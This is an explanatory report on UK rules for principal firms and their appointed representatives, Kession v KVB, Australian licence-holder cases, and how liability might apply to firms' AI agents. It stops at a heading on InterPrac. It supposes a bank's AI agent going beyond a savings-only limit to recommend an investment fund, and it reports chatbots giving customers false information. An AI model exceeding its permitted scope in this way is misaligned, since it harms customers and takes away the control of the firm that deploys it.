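The best argument for hosts is that supervision is their main business. A broker that appoints representatives as a sideline may have one part-time employee supervise them, as a firm in the 2016 review did. A host can hire experienced compliance staff and spread the cost over many representatives. The FCA accepts that hosting, when used well, can help new companies understand the rules before they apply for their own authorisation.

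The FCA's figures from 2021 do not show that hosts supervise better in practice. The average host had generated 14.3 supervisory cases, compared with 4.3 for the average principal firm, and the hosts' cases were more severe. But just over half of all principal firms had only one representative, and a host with many would probably generate more cases even if it supervised each of them as well as other principals did.

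Complaints are a fairer measure because the FCA adjusted them for revenue, and they showed a much smaller gap. The median host had 3.8 complaints per £1 million of revenue in the FCA's data, compared with 3.3 for other principal firms. For complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service, the figures were 1.4 and 1.1. The FCA had limited data on hosts and believed there were many it did not know about. If the hosts it knew about were those that had already caused trouble, even these differences may be exaggerated.

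The FCA attributed most problems at hosts to too few resources, poor controls and inexperience in their representatives' markets. A host may know the rules well but not understand a representative's business. A host with varied representatives also lacks the advantage of insurance firms whose representatives did business similar to their own.

Competition between hosts may also limit how much they spend on supervision. Vittoria complained that prospective representatives often treated hosting as a commodity and chose the lowest price. A host that spends more on supervision has to charge more or accept a lower profit, and the representatives choosing between hosts are the businesses it would supervise.

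## The stricter UK rules of 2022 and how firms followed them

In December 2021 the FCA proposed stricter rules for principal firms in every sector. Sheldon Mills, its executive director for consumers and competition, said at the time that the level of harm was "too high". The main changes took effect on 8 December 2022.

In 2024 the FCA checked how firms were following the 2022 rules. It chose the firms at random, so this check is better evidence of how common weak supervision is than the 2016 insurance review, which chose firms partly by risk.

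### The figures behind the reform

The FCA's consultation paper, CP21/34, compared principal firms with authorised firms that had no representatives. On average, principal firms generated 50% to 400% more supervisory cases, and the FCA found a difference in all five sectors it examined, including general insurance and wholesale markets.

As in the comparison between hosts and other principal firms, counting cases per firm exaggerates the difference, because some firms are responsible for many businesses. But complaints per £1 million of regulated revenue were also generally higher at principal firms, especially small ones. The only exception was mortgage intermediaries with regulated revenue below £200,000. The FCA's *Improvements to the Appointed Representatives regime* (2022), the policy statement that set out the final rules, added that supervisory cases per pound of revenue were also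 higher at principal firms.

The FCA also looked at claims on the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which pays customers when a financial firm cannot. Principal firms and their representatives accounted for 61% of the £1.1 billion in claims from the start of 2018 to mid-2019. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing those firms' share of the market's business, and a few large failures could have produced much of it.

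Together, the figures show that principal firms had more problems than other firms relative to the amount of business they did, but not that their representatives caused those problems. Firms reported a single total of complaints for themselves and all their representatives, so the FCA could not tell who had dealt with the customer. Firms that appoint representatives may also sell products that attract more complaints. The FCA acknowledged that its complaints data covered only retail firms and did not separate poor service from misleading advice.

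The FCA relied on these figures and on the findings of its 2016 and 2019 reviews. The reviews showed how poor supervision let harm happen, and the figures suggested that the problem extended beyond the two sectors reviewed.

### What changed in December 2022

The FCA did not change principal firms' basic duty to have adequate controls and resources. Much of what it added was a timetable for checking whether firms were meeting that duty and recording the result.

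A firm must now review each full representative at least once every 12 months. The review covers the fitness of the people who run the representative, its finances, and whether the firm's own controls and resources are good enough to oversee it. The firm must also carry out an extra review after certain events, such as a significant rise in complaints, a new business model or an appointment by a second principal firm. The firm does not have to review introducers in this way.

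Each year, the firm must also write a single self-assessment of how well it supervises all its representatives, including introducers. In it, the firm should identify any gaps and explain how it will close them. The firm's governing body, usually its board, must review and sign off the document. The firm does not routinely send it to the FCA but must produce it on request, so a poor self-assessment may go unnoticed for years.

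Firms now report complaints and revenue separately for each representative every year, which fills the gap in the data the reform was based on. When a firm appoints a full representative or an introducer, it must also tell the FCA whether the representative will pay the firm, and for what. This disclosure helps the FCA find firms with a conflict of interest, but it does not limit what firms can charge their representatives.

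The FCA also gave firms clearer grounds for ending an appointment. Its guidance lists circumstances in which a firm should probably do so, such as when it cannot fix a significant problem within a reasonable time. The FCA left the list incomplete because firms might otherwise have kept a bad representative whose failings were not on it. A firm that ends an appointment must take reasonable steps to ensure that the representative winds down the business in an orderly way.

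A firm may still delegate its own tasks to a representative, even compliance monitoring, which one firm in the 2016 review had delegated badly. Under the new guidance, the firm should have safeguards, including monitoring the delegated task more closely and ensuring there is no conflict of interest. Some respondents wanted the FCA to ban the delegation of compliance work, but the FCA kept the guidance general so that it would suit different sectors.

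Hosts must now tell the FCA before they start hosting, but the FCA placed no further restrictions on them. It had asked for views on stronger financial requirements for principal firms and on limits to their arrangements with representatives, but left both for later.

### What the industry objected to

The FCA received 107 responses, and most supported the proposals. Many principal firms said they were already doing some version of what it wanted.

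Most of the objections were about time and cost. SBPP (2022), which represents smaller firms, complained of "a barrage of regulatory change" when firms might be struggling to find the resources, and suggested phasing in the changes. The FCA Practitioner Panel (2022) supported the aim but warned that firms would need time to change their systems, particularly to collect revenue data.

Some respondents wanted at least 12 months to prepare. The FCA gave firms four months, but allowed them up to another year to complete their first annual reviews. It also extended the deadline for reporting complaints and revenue from 30 to 60 business days after the end of the firm's accounting year.

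Large networks thought a yearly review of every representative was excessive. Some respondents wanted to set the interval according to risk, and one suggestion was at least once every three years. The FCA kept the yearly review, noting that many firms said they already did one. But it dropped its plan to make the governing body consider each representative, so suitably senior staff can do the reviews and pass on only significant issues. After the first review, firms can concentrate on what has changed or become riskier.

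The FCA accepted that it had underestimated the cost for larger firms and raised its estimate, but still thought the benefits justified the rules.

Other respondents thought the proposals were too weak. A few wanted to phase out the whole regime, which the FCA has no power to do because Parliament created it. Others wanted principal firms to be liable for everything their representatives did, even outside the scope of their appointment. The FCA left that question to the Treasury.

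The FCA also decided not to go ahead "at this time" with a plan to list each representative's permitted activities on the Financial Services Register. It had argued that the existing entries could mislead customers, since they link a representative to a principal firm whose permissions may be much wider. But many respondents said customers would not find the extra information useful.

Several respondents doubted that the self-assessment would add anything. Some warned that the guidance on delegated tasks was so prescriptive that it could lead to "tick-box outcomes". Two years later the FCA complained of a tick-box approach, although mainly to the yearly reviews and self-assessments.

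### The 2024 check

The FCA's *Principal firms embedding the new rules for effective appointed representative oversight* (2024) reports the results of a telephone survey of 251 principal firms and a review of documents from another 23, together about 10% of all principal firms. The FCA selected both groups at random from firms in a range of sectors and with different numbers of representatives.

In the telephone survey, 96% of firms said they were very confident that they were implementing the new rules effectively. Yet one in five had not done the required checks, so at least about 16% of all the firms were very confident despite having missed a required check. The FCA thought there was "likely some over-confidence".

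The 23 in-depth assessments showed how good the checks were:

| | Telephone survey: firms that said they had done it | In-depth sample: firms that had done it | In-depth sample: share of those done that were of good quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly review of representatives | About 90% | 82% | 43% |
| Yearly self-assessment | About 80% | 83% | 52% |

The completion rates in the two samples are fairly close, so there is little sign that firms lied on the telephone about doing the work. The bigger problem was the quality of the work, since only about 8 of the 23 firms had good yearly reviews and about 10 had a good self-assessment. These counts are approximate because the FCA published only percentages.

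If 8 of the 23 sampled firms had good yearly reviews, the true share among all principal firms could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 55%, because the sample is small. Even at 55%, nearly half of firms would have lacked a good review more than a year after the rules took effect.

The samples also count principal firms, not the representatives customers deal with. Because so many of these firms have only one representative, a typical firm in the sample may have been responsible for very few. The results therefore cannot show what proportion of representatives were poorly supervised.

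The FCA mostly judged documents, and it did not report whether customers of these firms had lost money. As in 2016, a firm with poor records may still have supervised properly. A firm could also produce an excellent document and then ignore it.

### Procedure without supervision

Some firms used templates that left out required questions, such as whether the firm's own controls were adequate or whether the representative's business might harm customers. In some yearly reviews, the firm looked at the representative's website and read its declaration. In others, the firm relied on the representative's emailed answers to questions about itself. The FCA reminded firms that they, not their representatives, were responsible for carrying out the review.

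A declaration contains only what the representative knows and is willing to admit. For example, one of Alsford's representatives reported perfect call-monitoring figures, and a yearly review based on those figures would have found nothing wrong.

The better firms collected evidence that could contradict their representatives. Some compared representatives' monthly activity reports with their own data. Others sent mystery shoppers, visited in person or checked client files at random. Some set up alerts for changes to representatives' websites.

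Two-thirds of the firms in the telephone survey said they used data and management information to make sure representatives stayed within scope. About half said they made regular visits or held regular meetings, and fewer than a third said they checked what customers see, such as websites, social media and leaflets. Some firms may have forgotten to mention checks they made, and others may have exaggerated.

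Firms in the 2019 investment review had also neglected websites, although these are among the easiest things to check. The two reviews covered different kinds of firm, so they do not show whether firms had improved.

Supervision also requires acting on what the checks find. Some firms did not deal with the problems their monitoring found, or did not report significant ones to the board. In good self-assessments, firms listed their weaknesses, ranked them by urgency and set dates for fixing them. If a self-assessment lists no weaknesses, a board cannot easily tell whether the firm supervises well or did not look for weaknesses.

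Most firms had not changed how they appointed or dismissed representatives. Some had not needed to do either since the rules changed, and others were confident in their existing procedures. About 10% had introduced a new approach to appointments, with more detailed checks on finances, business models and the competence of staff. The FCA criticised firms that relied on automated background checks with no human judgement.

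In the FCA's announcement of the findings, Jane Savidge, who then led its work on appointed representatives, said some firms were taking a "bare minimum" approach. The FCA followed up with firms in the review and promised swift action against poor supervision in future.

Part of the difficulty may be that a regulator with some 2,400 principal firms to watch has to rely heavily on records. Bruns (2026) wrote in *Appointed representatives*, a column for financial advisers, "The FCA doesn't just want oversight, it wants evidence". A firm can respond by supervising better and recording it, but just producing more records is cheaper.

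A bank could easily do the same with an AI agent. If it only read the supplier's own test results for its yearly review, it would have a complete file but no independent evidence of how the agent treated customers. This is an inference from the comparison, since the 2024 check did not cover AI.

### Fewer principal firms

The FCA expected the numbers of principal firms and representatives to stay fairly stable under the new rules, with perhaps 10% leaving. In December 2021 there were around 3,600 principal firms and 40,000 representatives. By September 2026 the number of principal firms had fallen by about a third and the number of representatives by about a sixth. In the latest figures, the number of principal firms fell by 88, or 4%, according to Professional Adviser.

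The stricter rules are only one possible cause. The FCA had also begun charging principal firms £250 a year for each full representative and £75 for each introducer. In general insurance and protection, the number of representatives was already falling well before 2022. Kenning reported that it fell by another 311 in the year to September 2026.

If the firms that left were the worst supervisors, customers are better off. But the remaining firms now supervise an average of 14 representatives each, up from about 11 in 2021.

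The FCA said it would judge the reform partly by whether complaints and supervisory cases fell. It expected both to rise at first, because closer scrutiny would uncover more misconduct. An early rise would therefore not show that the rules had failed, and the test is whether the numbers fall over several years.

### The Treasury's proposals

The FCA cannot change the legislation behind the regime. On 11 August 2025 the Treasury announced that it would keep the regime but reform it. Travers Smith's *Principal Permissions* called this a relief for the industry after speculation about abolition. The Treasury published detailed proposals in February 2026, which *HM Treasury Consults on Significant Reforms to the Appointed Representatives Regime* (Barling, Odgers and Braimoh, 2026) described as potentially the most significant changes to the regime's legislation in over two decades.

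Under the main proposal, an authorised firm would need the FCA's permission to act as a principal. HM Treasury's *Consultation* (2026) argues that a firm may run its own business properly but be ill equipped to oversee somebody else's. The FCA could refuse permission, attach conditions to it or later withdraw it. Parliament made a similar change in 2023 for firms that approve the financial advertising of unauthorised businesses.

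HFW's *Amendments to the regulation of principals and appointed representatives* predicted that the permission to appoint representatives would require an amendment to section 39, which exempts them. The Treasury now plans to amend that section for other purposes, but the exemption would not depend on the firm having the permission. A firm that appointed a representative without it would therefore be in breach, but the representative would not be committing a crime.

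Existing principal firms would receive the permission automatically, because the Treasury does not want to disrupt their business. Some firms that have only introducers might get a narrower version. A firm that had not done its yearly reviews could therefore keep its representatives and appoint more, unless the FCA stepped in. For existing firms, the value of the reform depends on how readily the FCA uses its power to restrict or withdraw permission.

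The Treasury's second proposal would let the Financial Ombudsman Service consider a complaint against the representative itself, as a last resort, when the principal firm is not responsible for what the representative did. The ombudsman currently has to turn these customers away. The Supreme Court ruled on the limits of the principal's responsibility in 2026, in Kession v KVB.

In *Treasury's AR consultation*, Baxter reports that this was the part that worried the industry, and quotes the objection that the ombudsman service "needs to be overhauled as it is". HM Treasury says the extension will fit the conclusions of a separate review of the service, published in July 2025. It adds that these cases are few and have been declining, and that the principal firm would still answer for the vast majority of complaints.

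A more practical weakness, which the Treasury accepts, is that many representatives are small and might be unable to pay a large award. If an award caused a representative to fail, the customer might be able to claim from the compensation scheme, but the Treasury does not expect such claims to add much to the scheme's costs.

The third proposal would bring representatives under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which sets standards of conduct for staff and makes senior managers individually accountable for their areas. Representatives are still under an older system, in which about 38,000 of their people need the FCA's approval. Many would no longer need it, because principal firms would test their fitness instead. The FCA could also create a senior role in principal firms responsible for overseeing representatives.

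A named senior manager would make it harder for a board to neglect its representatives. But the proposal would also give principal firms more of the vetting. These firms were supposed to include fitness in their yearly reviews, which the FCA often found inadequate in 2024.

The consultation closed on 9 April 2026. A week later, the Treasury was considering the responses before publishing its next steps, according to Buzzacott's *HM Treasury consultation launched as Appointed Representatives regime is under review* (2026). No decision appears to have followed by early December.

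Meanwhile, the FCA has begun looking at delegated authority, a related arrangement in insurance. Under this arrangement, an insurer lets another firm, such as a managing general agent, do some of its work, for example accepting customers or handling claims. *FCA outlines next steps with delegated authority deep dive* (Hughes, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the FCA was preparing to examine these arrangements more closely and was sending out a request for information. Managing general agents generally have their own authorisation, so the FCA can hold them to its rules directly as well as through the insurer.

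## Who answers when a representative exceeds its permission: Kession v KVB

The representative in Kession v KVB had agreed not to deal with ordinary investors, but did so anyway. *Supreme Court clarifies scope of liability under section 39(3) of FSMA* (Sims, Jagasia and Mallin-Martin, 2026), written by the investors' barristers, notes that until 2026 the UK Supreme Court had never considered whether a principal firm could use its agreement with a representative to limit its responsibility under section 39.

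### The agreement and the investors

Kession Capital was an authorised firm that could advise on investments and arrange deals in them, but apparently not for retail clients, the FCA's category for ordinary customers. On 30 June 2015 it appointed Jacob Hopkins McKenzie (JHM) as its representative. JHM paid Kession a fixed monthly fee and promised to cover any claims that arose from its work, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Kession Capital Ltd (in Liquidation) v KVB Consultants Ltd and others* (2026). The agreement allowed JHM to deal with professional clients, such as large institutions and experienced investors, and stated in several places that it must not deal with retail clients.

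JHM promoted schemes to buy properties, develop them as housing and sell them. All the schemes failed, and the investors lost the £1.7 million they had put in. JHM had classified every investor as a professional client, but all but one of those who sued said they were retail clients.

In 2021 the investors sued JHM, its director, the companies that held the properties, a legal practice and Kession. JHM and the property companies were insolvent, and the director went bankrupt. Kession was in liquidation by the time of the Supreme Court's judgment, so even if the investors won, they might recover only what its remaining assets and any insurance could pay.

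### How the lower courts ruled

In July 2023 a High Court judge gave the investors judgment against Kession without a trial. He held that JHM's business was marketing investments, and that a term about which customers to approach was only an instruction on how to conduct that business. He reasoned that otherwise a mistake in classifying a customer would deprive JHM of its exemption and the customer of their protection. He refused to decide two other claims without a trial, including one that Kession had broken the FCA's rules on supervising representatives.

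The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2024 by two to one. Lord Justice Males thought classifying a customer was much like judging whether an investment suits them. A principal firm cannot escape responsibility for unsuitable advice by permitting its representative to give only suitable advice. In his view, Kession had similarly trusted JHM to classify customers and could not accept responsibility only when JHM got it right. He also thought it made little sense to give professional investors a claim against Kession but not retail investors, who need more protection.

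Lord Justice Lewison dissented. He was troubled that the majority's reading would let a firm permit its representative to do business the firm itself had no permission to do.

### Why the Supreme Court found Kession not liable

On 1 April 2026 five Supreme Court judges unanimously ruled for Kession. Section 39 lets a firm accept responsibility for "the whole or part" of a type of business, so the case depended on whether dealing with retail clients was a "part" of advising on investments and arranging deals.

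Lord Richards, who wrote the judgment, thought retail work was plainly a part of a firm's business. Nobody would find it odd to call a supplier's retail customers part of its business. The FCA's rules also treat retail work as distinct. In 2015, for example, anyone advising retail clients on securities needed one of 38 approved qualifications. The FCA can also limit a firm's own permission to professional clients.

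The judges disagreed more deeply about what section 39 is for. The Court of Appeal had endorsed an earlier judge's view that the section's whole point was to give customers a "long stop liability target", someone to sue if the representative could not pay. Lord Richards thought the section protects customers mainly by preventing harm, because the principal firm takes the regulator's place in choosing and monitoring the representative. A firm that knows only professional business is badly equipped to do that for retail business. It might also have good reason to think a representative competent to serve professionals but nobody else.

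He also relied on the link between a firm's responsibility and its representative's exemption. If Kession had been responsible for JHM's retail business, JHM would have been exempt for that business and would have committed no offence by ignoring the ban. Under the Supreme Court's reading, a representative that acts outside its scope commits a crime and cannot enforce the resulting agreements against its customers.

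Firms still cannot limit their responsibility by telling representatives to follow the rules. A firm that tells a representative to "advise only on shares" is not responsible for its advice on property, because the instruction limits what business the representative may do. But "give only suitable advice" is about how to do that business, so the firm remains responsible for bad advice. Lord Richards treated the ban on retail clients as a limit on what business the representative may do. He accepted that someone has to assess an investor who asks for professional status, but thought this much simpler than judging whether an investment is suitable. As a result, a customer can lose their claim against the firm because the representative classified them wrongly.

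### Anderson v Sense Network

Lord Richards had also written the Court of Appeal's judgment in Anderson v Sense Network in 2019, and the Supreme Court built on it. Sense was the principal firm of Midas, a financial adviser in Aberdeen. Midas's owner, Alistair Greig, told customers he could put their money into a special high-interest account at the Royal Bank of Scotland. The account did not exist, and Greig used later customers' deposits to repay earlier customers. When the FCA intervened in 2014, he owed 279 people £12.8 million and had £379,000 available, according to Crimeline's *Anderson v Sense Network Ltd*.

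Sense's agreement allowed Midas to sell only products from institutions that had an agency arrangement with Sense. Greig's scheme was not such a product, so the court held that Sense had not accepted responsibility for it. The 95 claimants also argued that Sense was liable for Midas as an employer is for its staff. The court rejected this argument because Midas was running its own business. The Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal, as Hailsham Chambers reported in December 2019.

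In Anderson, Greig kept documents out of the system Sense used for monitoring and ran the money through a separate bank account. The trial judge called Sense "a very good firm" at supervision and did not blame it for missing the fraud. In Kession, by contrast, the outcome depended on the statute and the agreement, and would have been the same whether Kession had supervised JHM well or badly.

### The case for and against narrow responsibility

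A firm that can limit the business it answers for can plan how to supervise that business, hire people who know it, price the risk and buy insurance. Lord Richards warned of "regulatory overkill" and thought that wider liability would discourage firms from appointing representatives unless both firm and representative were competent to serve every kind of customer.

Sense's barristers also argued in Hailsham Chambers' *Anderson v Sense Network* that if a firm with good supervision had to pay for a fraud it could not have discovered, other firms would see little point in doing more than the minimum. They added that advisers already found insurance difficult and expensive to get, and that customers gain nothing from a judgment against a firm that cannot pay.

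This is a good argument for protecting Sense, but the rule also protects careless firms. The property schemes were the only business JHM did under its agreement. A principal firm that read a sample of client files would probably have seen what kind of people were investing. A firm that never read any would be equally free of responsibility under section 39, so it could write a narrow agreement, collect a monthly fee and save the cost of checking.

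Customers can do little to protect themselves, because they do not normally see the agreement, and the FCA has shelved its plan to show each representative's permitted activities on the public register. They can sue the representative, but in both cases the representative had far too little money to repay them. Simmons & Simmons' *Supreme Court narrows principals' liability for ARs under FSMA* (2026) welcomes the ruling on behalf of principal firms but accepts that it exposes a gap in consumer protection. The Treasury's proposed ombudsman reform is meant to close that gap.

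A firm that doesn't enforce the limits it sets on a representative still runs some risk. The FCA can punish it for poor supervision even if it owes the customers nothing under section 39. DWF, the law firm that acted for Kession, tells principal firms in *Translating SUP12 into practice* (2026) that monitoring "has never been more important" since the judgment. The Supreme Court did not rule on the investors' separate claim that Kession had broken the supervision rules, and Lord Richards suggested that the FCA might be able to widen firms' responsibility through its own rules.

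One way to do that would be to make firms liable for business outside the agreement if reasonable supervision would have detected it, a test that section 39 does not contain. Sense would still have escaped liability, but a firm that never opened a client file would have been liable.

### What a written limit is worth for an AI agent

The Kession ruling interprets section 39, which does not apply to software, so it decides nothing about AI agents. But it shows how much depends on the representative being a legal person.

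Suppose a bank tells its AI agent to answer questions about savings accounts only, and the agent recommends an investment fund to a customer. A representative that did this would be a separate business acting without exemption, so the authorities could prosecute it and the customer could sue it. An AI agent has no money and cannot be prosecuted or sued. If the bank is not responsible, the customer has to find another company that is, or bear the loss.

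The limit might even count against the bank. If Kession had used software instead of JHM, and the software had dealt with retail clients, Kession would probably have been doing that business itself. It would then have broken the same ban on retail business that protected it in the actual case. An authorised firm that exceeds its own permission commits no crime, but the FCA can fine it and customers may be able to claim compensation. This is an inference from the statute, and no court appears to have decided such a case.

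A bank can still make a limit useful by building it into the system. An agent without access to the bank's investment platform cannot place an order there, whatever it tells a customer. But it could give the customer bad advice, and the early court cases are about what chatbots said.

### Moffatt v Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied for the reduction and did not get it.

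In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

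The airline's correct policy was one click away, and that did not help the airline. A bank that relied on an instruction to its AI agent that the customer had not seen would seem to be in a weaker position.

But this was a small claim before a tribunal in British Columbia, and Air Canada defended it poorly. The airline did not explain what kind of chatbot it used or produce the contract terms it relied on. The tribunal also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so the decision leaves open whether a company that had taken such care would have to pay.

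### Rulings and rules since 2025

A German case is closer to the position of a bank that buys its AI agent. A chatbot used by Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, told a user that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They were doctors but had no such qualification. A consumer association sued. Aesthetify replied that an outside contractor had built the chatbot and trained it using only accurate material from the company, and that the chatbot worked autonomously.

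In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, holding that the chatbot was a technical means the company used to communicate with customers. After the complaint, the company had the chatbot given a new instruction and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist, and the court treated this as evidence of control. The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The case did not involve customer compensation. The ruling was not final as of June 2026, because the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

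DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the German and Canadian decisions may show a trend towards "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for chatbots on their own websites. Strict liability goes further than Moffatt, which was about negligence, and two modest cases are weak evidence of a trend.

A California statute enacted in 2025, AB 316, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as DLA Piper explains. The defendant can still dispute causation or foreseeability, or argue that others were partly at fault.

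In March 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published the guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. The CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or provides it. Businesses that break consumer law risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The guidance is the CMA's view of existing law, and British courts have yet to test it.

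An American case from August 2026 concerned an agent that works for the customer. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser assistant can shop on Amazon for its users, under a federal law against unauthorised access to computers. A federal appeals court lifted an order against Perplexity because the user was the one who accessed Amazon's site, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). ZwillGen quotes the court as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person" under the statute and noting "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents. The decision covers one statute and an early stage of the case. But if other courts also treat an agent as its user's tool, a customer who sends their own agent to a bank may have to answer for what it does there.

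### Who is left to pay

When a bank's AI agent harms a customer, the bank is the obvious defendant because the customer dealt with the bank and knows its name, and the bank can usually afford to pay compensation.

The supplier is harder to pursue, since the customer may have no contract with it and may not know who it is. But courts have begun to let people pursue AI companies directly. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). Google said it would appeal, according to ASIS International. But Google published those summaries under its own name, so it was in the bank's position as well as the supplier's. The American case against Workday, which sells hiring software, is a better parallel. PYMNTS reports that a court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool acted as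 the employer's agent.

From December 2026 a new EU directive makes it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by defective AI software, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). In the United States, the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts were unlikely to hold AI makers liable without fault. If he is right, claimants would have to show that the maker was careless in testing, releasing or monitoring the system.

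A bank that has compensated customers for an AI agent's mistakes can try to recover the money from the agent's supplier, as a principal firm can from its representative. JHM's promise to cover claims against Kession would have been worthless once JHM was insolvent. A large AI supplier may be able to pay, but its contract may limit what it owes. *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance industry report that standard supplier contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. Under such a cap, a bank that paid £100,000 a year for an agent and owed customers £1 million for its mistakes could recover at most £100,000.

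Insurance helps only if the policy covers what the agent did. One broker in the FCA's 2016 review had not noticed that its policy did not explicitly cover its representatives' conduct, and a bank could make the same mistake with an AI agent. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that insurers, as well as courts and regulators, are leaving businesses to pay for their chatbots' errors.

The customer bears any loss that nobody else covers, including losses too small to pursue or impossible to prove. Moffatt had a screenshot of what the chatbot wrote. A customer who spoke to an AI agent by phone might have no record of the conversation and would have to rely on the bank's.

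## Australian licence holders and their advisers: RI Advice and InterPrac

An Australian financial adviser can work under another firm's licence, much as a British representative works under its principal firm's authorisation. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) regulates licence holders and has also reviewed how they use AI. ASIC took one licence holder, RI Advice, to court twice, and the Federal Court ruled against the firm in 2021 and 2022. ASIC sued another, InterPrac, in November 2025, and the court has not yet decided that case. All sums below are in Australian dollars.

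### What a licence holder must do

Section 916A of Australia's Corporations Act lets a licence holder authorise people and companies to provide financial services on its behalf. RI Advice authorised independently owned businesses this way, on standard contract terms.

Under section 961L, the licence holder must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that its representatives follow the rules on advising ordinary customers. These rules broadly require advisers to act in the client's best interests, give appropriate advice and put the client's interests ahead of their own. A licence holder that fails to take these steps can face a financial penalty. Section 912A also requires it to do "all things necessary" to ensure that its services are efficient, honest and fair, and to have adequate systems for managing risk.

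A licence holder that took reasonable steps in supervising its advisers has not broken section 961L, even if one of them mistreated a client. Britain's section 39, by contrast, can make a firm liable however well it supervised. A ruling that a firm broke section 961L is therefore better evidence of poor supervision than a British ruling that a firm is liable.

### The warnings about John Doyle

RI Advice belonged to the bank ANZ when it authorised John Doyle in May 2013. Doyle had worked in financial services since about 1967. He recommended two complex investment products to clients and received commissions on them upfront and for as long as the clients stayed invested. RI accepted that neither product was on its approved list, so Doyle needed ANZ's permission before recommending them.

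On the second day of the trial, Doyle admitted breaking the advice rules, but RI contested the case. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v RI Advice Group Pty Ltd* (Moshinsky, 2021), the judge held that ASIC had "substantially" made out its case and found that RI had failed to take reasonable steps in each of five periods between November 2013 and June 2016. The following account of what RI knew comes from ASIC's claim, so the judge may not have accepted every detail.

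RI recruited Doyle from a firm that was about to give up its licence. ASIC had imposed extra conditions on that licence because of misconduct by advisers. Before appointing him, RI obtained a report on his files from that firm, and an ANZ employee also reviewed some of them. Both found deficiencies. RI also had documents showing that dozens of his clients already held earlier versions of the two products.

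RI put new advisers through "pre-vetting", in which they had to send advice to an ANZ team for approval before giving it to a client. To pass, they needed approval for at least two of three files in each area of advice. RI expected this to take about three months, but Doyle took 18 months. By June 2014, more than a year after his appointment, he had submitted six files for a first check, and the team had approved one.

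RI's regular reports showed large sums coming in from Doyle's clients. He could not have been doing that much business and sending all his advice for approval. RI could have discovered this just by comparing those sums with the amount of advice he submitted, since it had both figures.

Instead, RI's staff helped Doyle pass. A manager and a paraplanner, who prepares advice documents for advisers, gave him extensive help with his files. A regional manager asked the ANZ team to count a file that had passed only on the second attempt, although RI's rules did not allow such files to count. RI did not audit Doyle's files during these 18 months, and its disciplinary procedure did not cover advisers in pre-vetting.

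Doyle failed his first audit in February 2015. Later that year, ANZ reviewed a selection of his files and gave them the worst possible rating. RI kept him for another year. ASIC said this also kept his clients and their money with RI.

RI argued that its systems had worked, because they had caught Doyle avoiding its rules and led to an investigation and a client compensation programme. It also said that it had supervised him closely after the failed audit, and that ASIC was judging it with hindsight. The law requires only reasonable steps, and a careful firm can miss a determined rule-breaker, but the mismatch between Doyle's sales and his submissions was visible at the time. ASIC's *Court finds RI Advice liable for failing to supervise financial adviser* (2021) reports that the court found RI had no adequate process for noticing when advisers avoided quality checks or recommended unapproved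 products.

The court ordered RI to pay a $6 million penalty and Doyle to pay $80,000, as Money Management's *RI Advice to pay $6m penalty* reports.

### Nine security incidents at representatives' offices

ASIC's other case against RI was about computer security. *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v RI Advice Group Pty Ltd* (Rofe, 2022) describes nine incidents at the offices of RI's representatives between June 2014 and May 2020. In one, hackers used an adviser's email account to ask clients for money, and a client transferred about $50,000. In another, an attacker held files on about 220 clients for ransom, and the office never recovered them. In the worst, an intruder had access to an office's server for several months from December 2017. This compromised the personal information of several thousand clients, some of whom reported unauthorised use of it.

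Investigators found basic weaknesses at the offices concerned. Some had no up-to-date antivirus software or did not make backups. Some staff shared passwords, and at one office everyone used the same password.

RI's contracts with its representatives already covered information security, and its professional standards dealt with antivirus software, backups and passwords. RI had also provided training and a way to report incidents. But it had not made sure that the offices followed the standards. It began monitoring and auditing compliance after another financial group, IOOF, bought it in October 2018.

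The court declared that RI had broken its general duties under section 912A from 15 May 2018, the day it learned of the worst incident, to 5 August 2021. RI admitted that its systems had also been inadequate before May 2018, and that it had taken too long to put better ones in place across its network. The court ordered RI to pay $750,000 towards ASIC's costs and to hire a security expert to identify any further measures it needed. ASIC originally asked for a penalty, but the agreed orders did not include one.

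The parties settled just before the trial, so nobody tested the evidence in court. RI's admissions are still good evidence of what happened at the offices, but the case is a weaker guide to how a court would rule if a licence holder contested the claims.

Nobody in this case alleged that the representatives had given bad advice. RI could have checked every file for unsuitable recommendations and still missed an unprotected server. The incidents were spread over six years and several offices, so each could have looked like bad luck at one office. The law firm Ashurst, in *Beyond Cyber Key lessons in ASIC v RI Advice Group*, advises licence holders to "join the dots", because a few small incidents can together reveal a wider weakness.

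A bank could have the same problem with an AI agent that stores customers' data on its supplier's computers. The bank could not find out whether those computers were secure by reviewing the agent's conversations. This is an inference, since RI's representatives were ordinary advice businesses, not AI agents.

### What ASIC alleges against InterPrac

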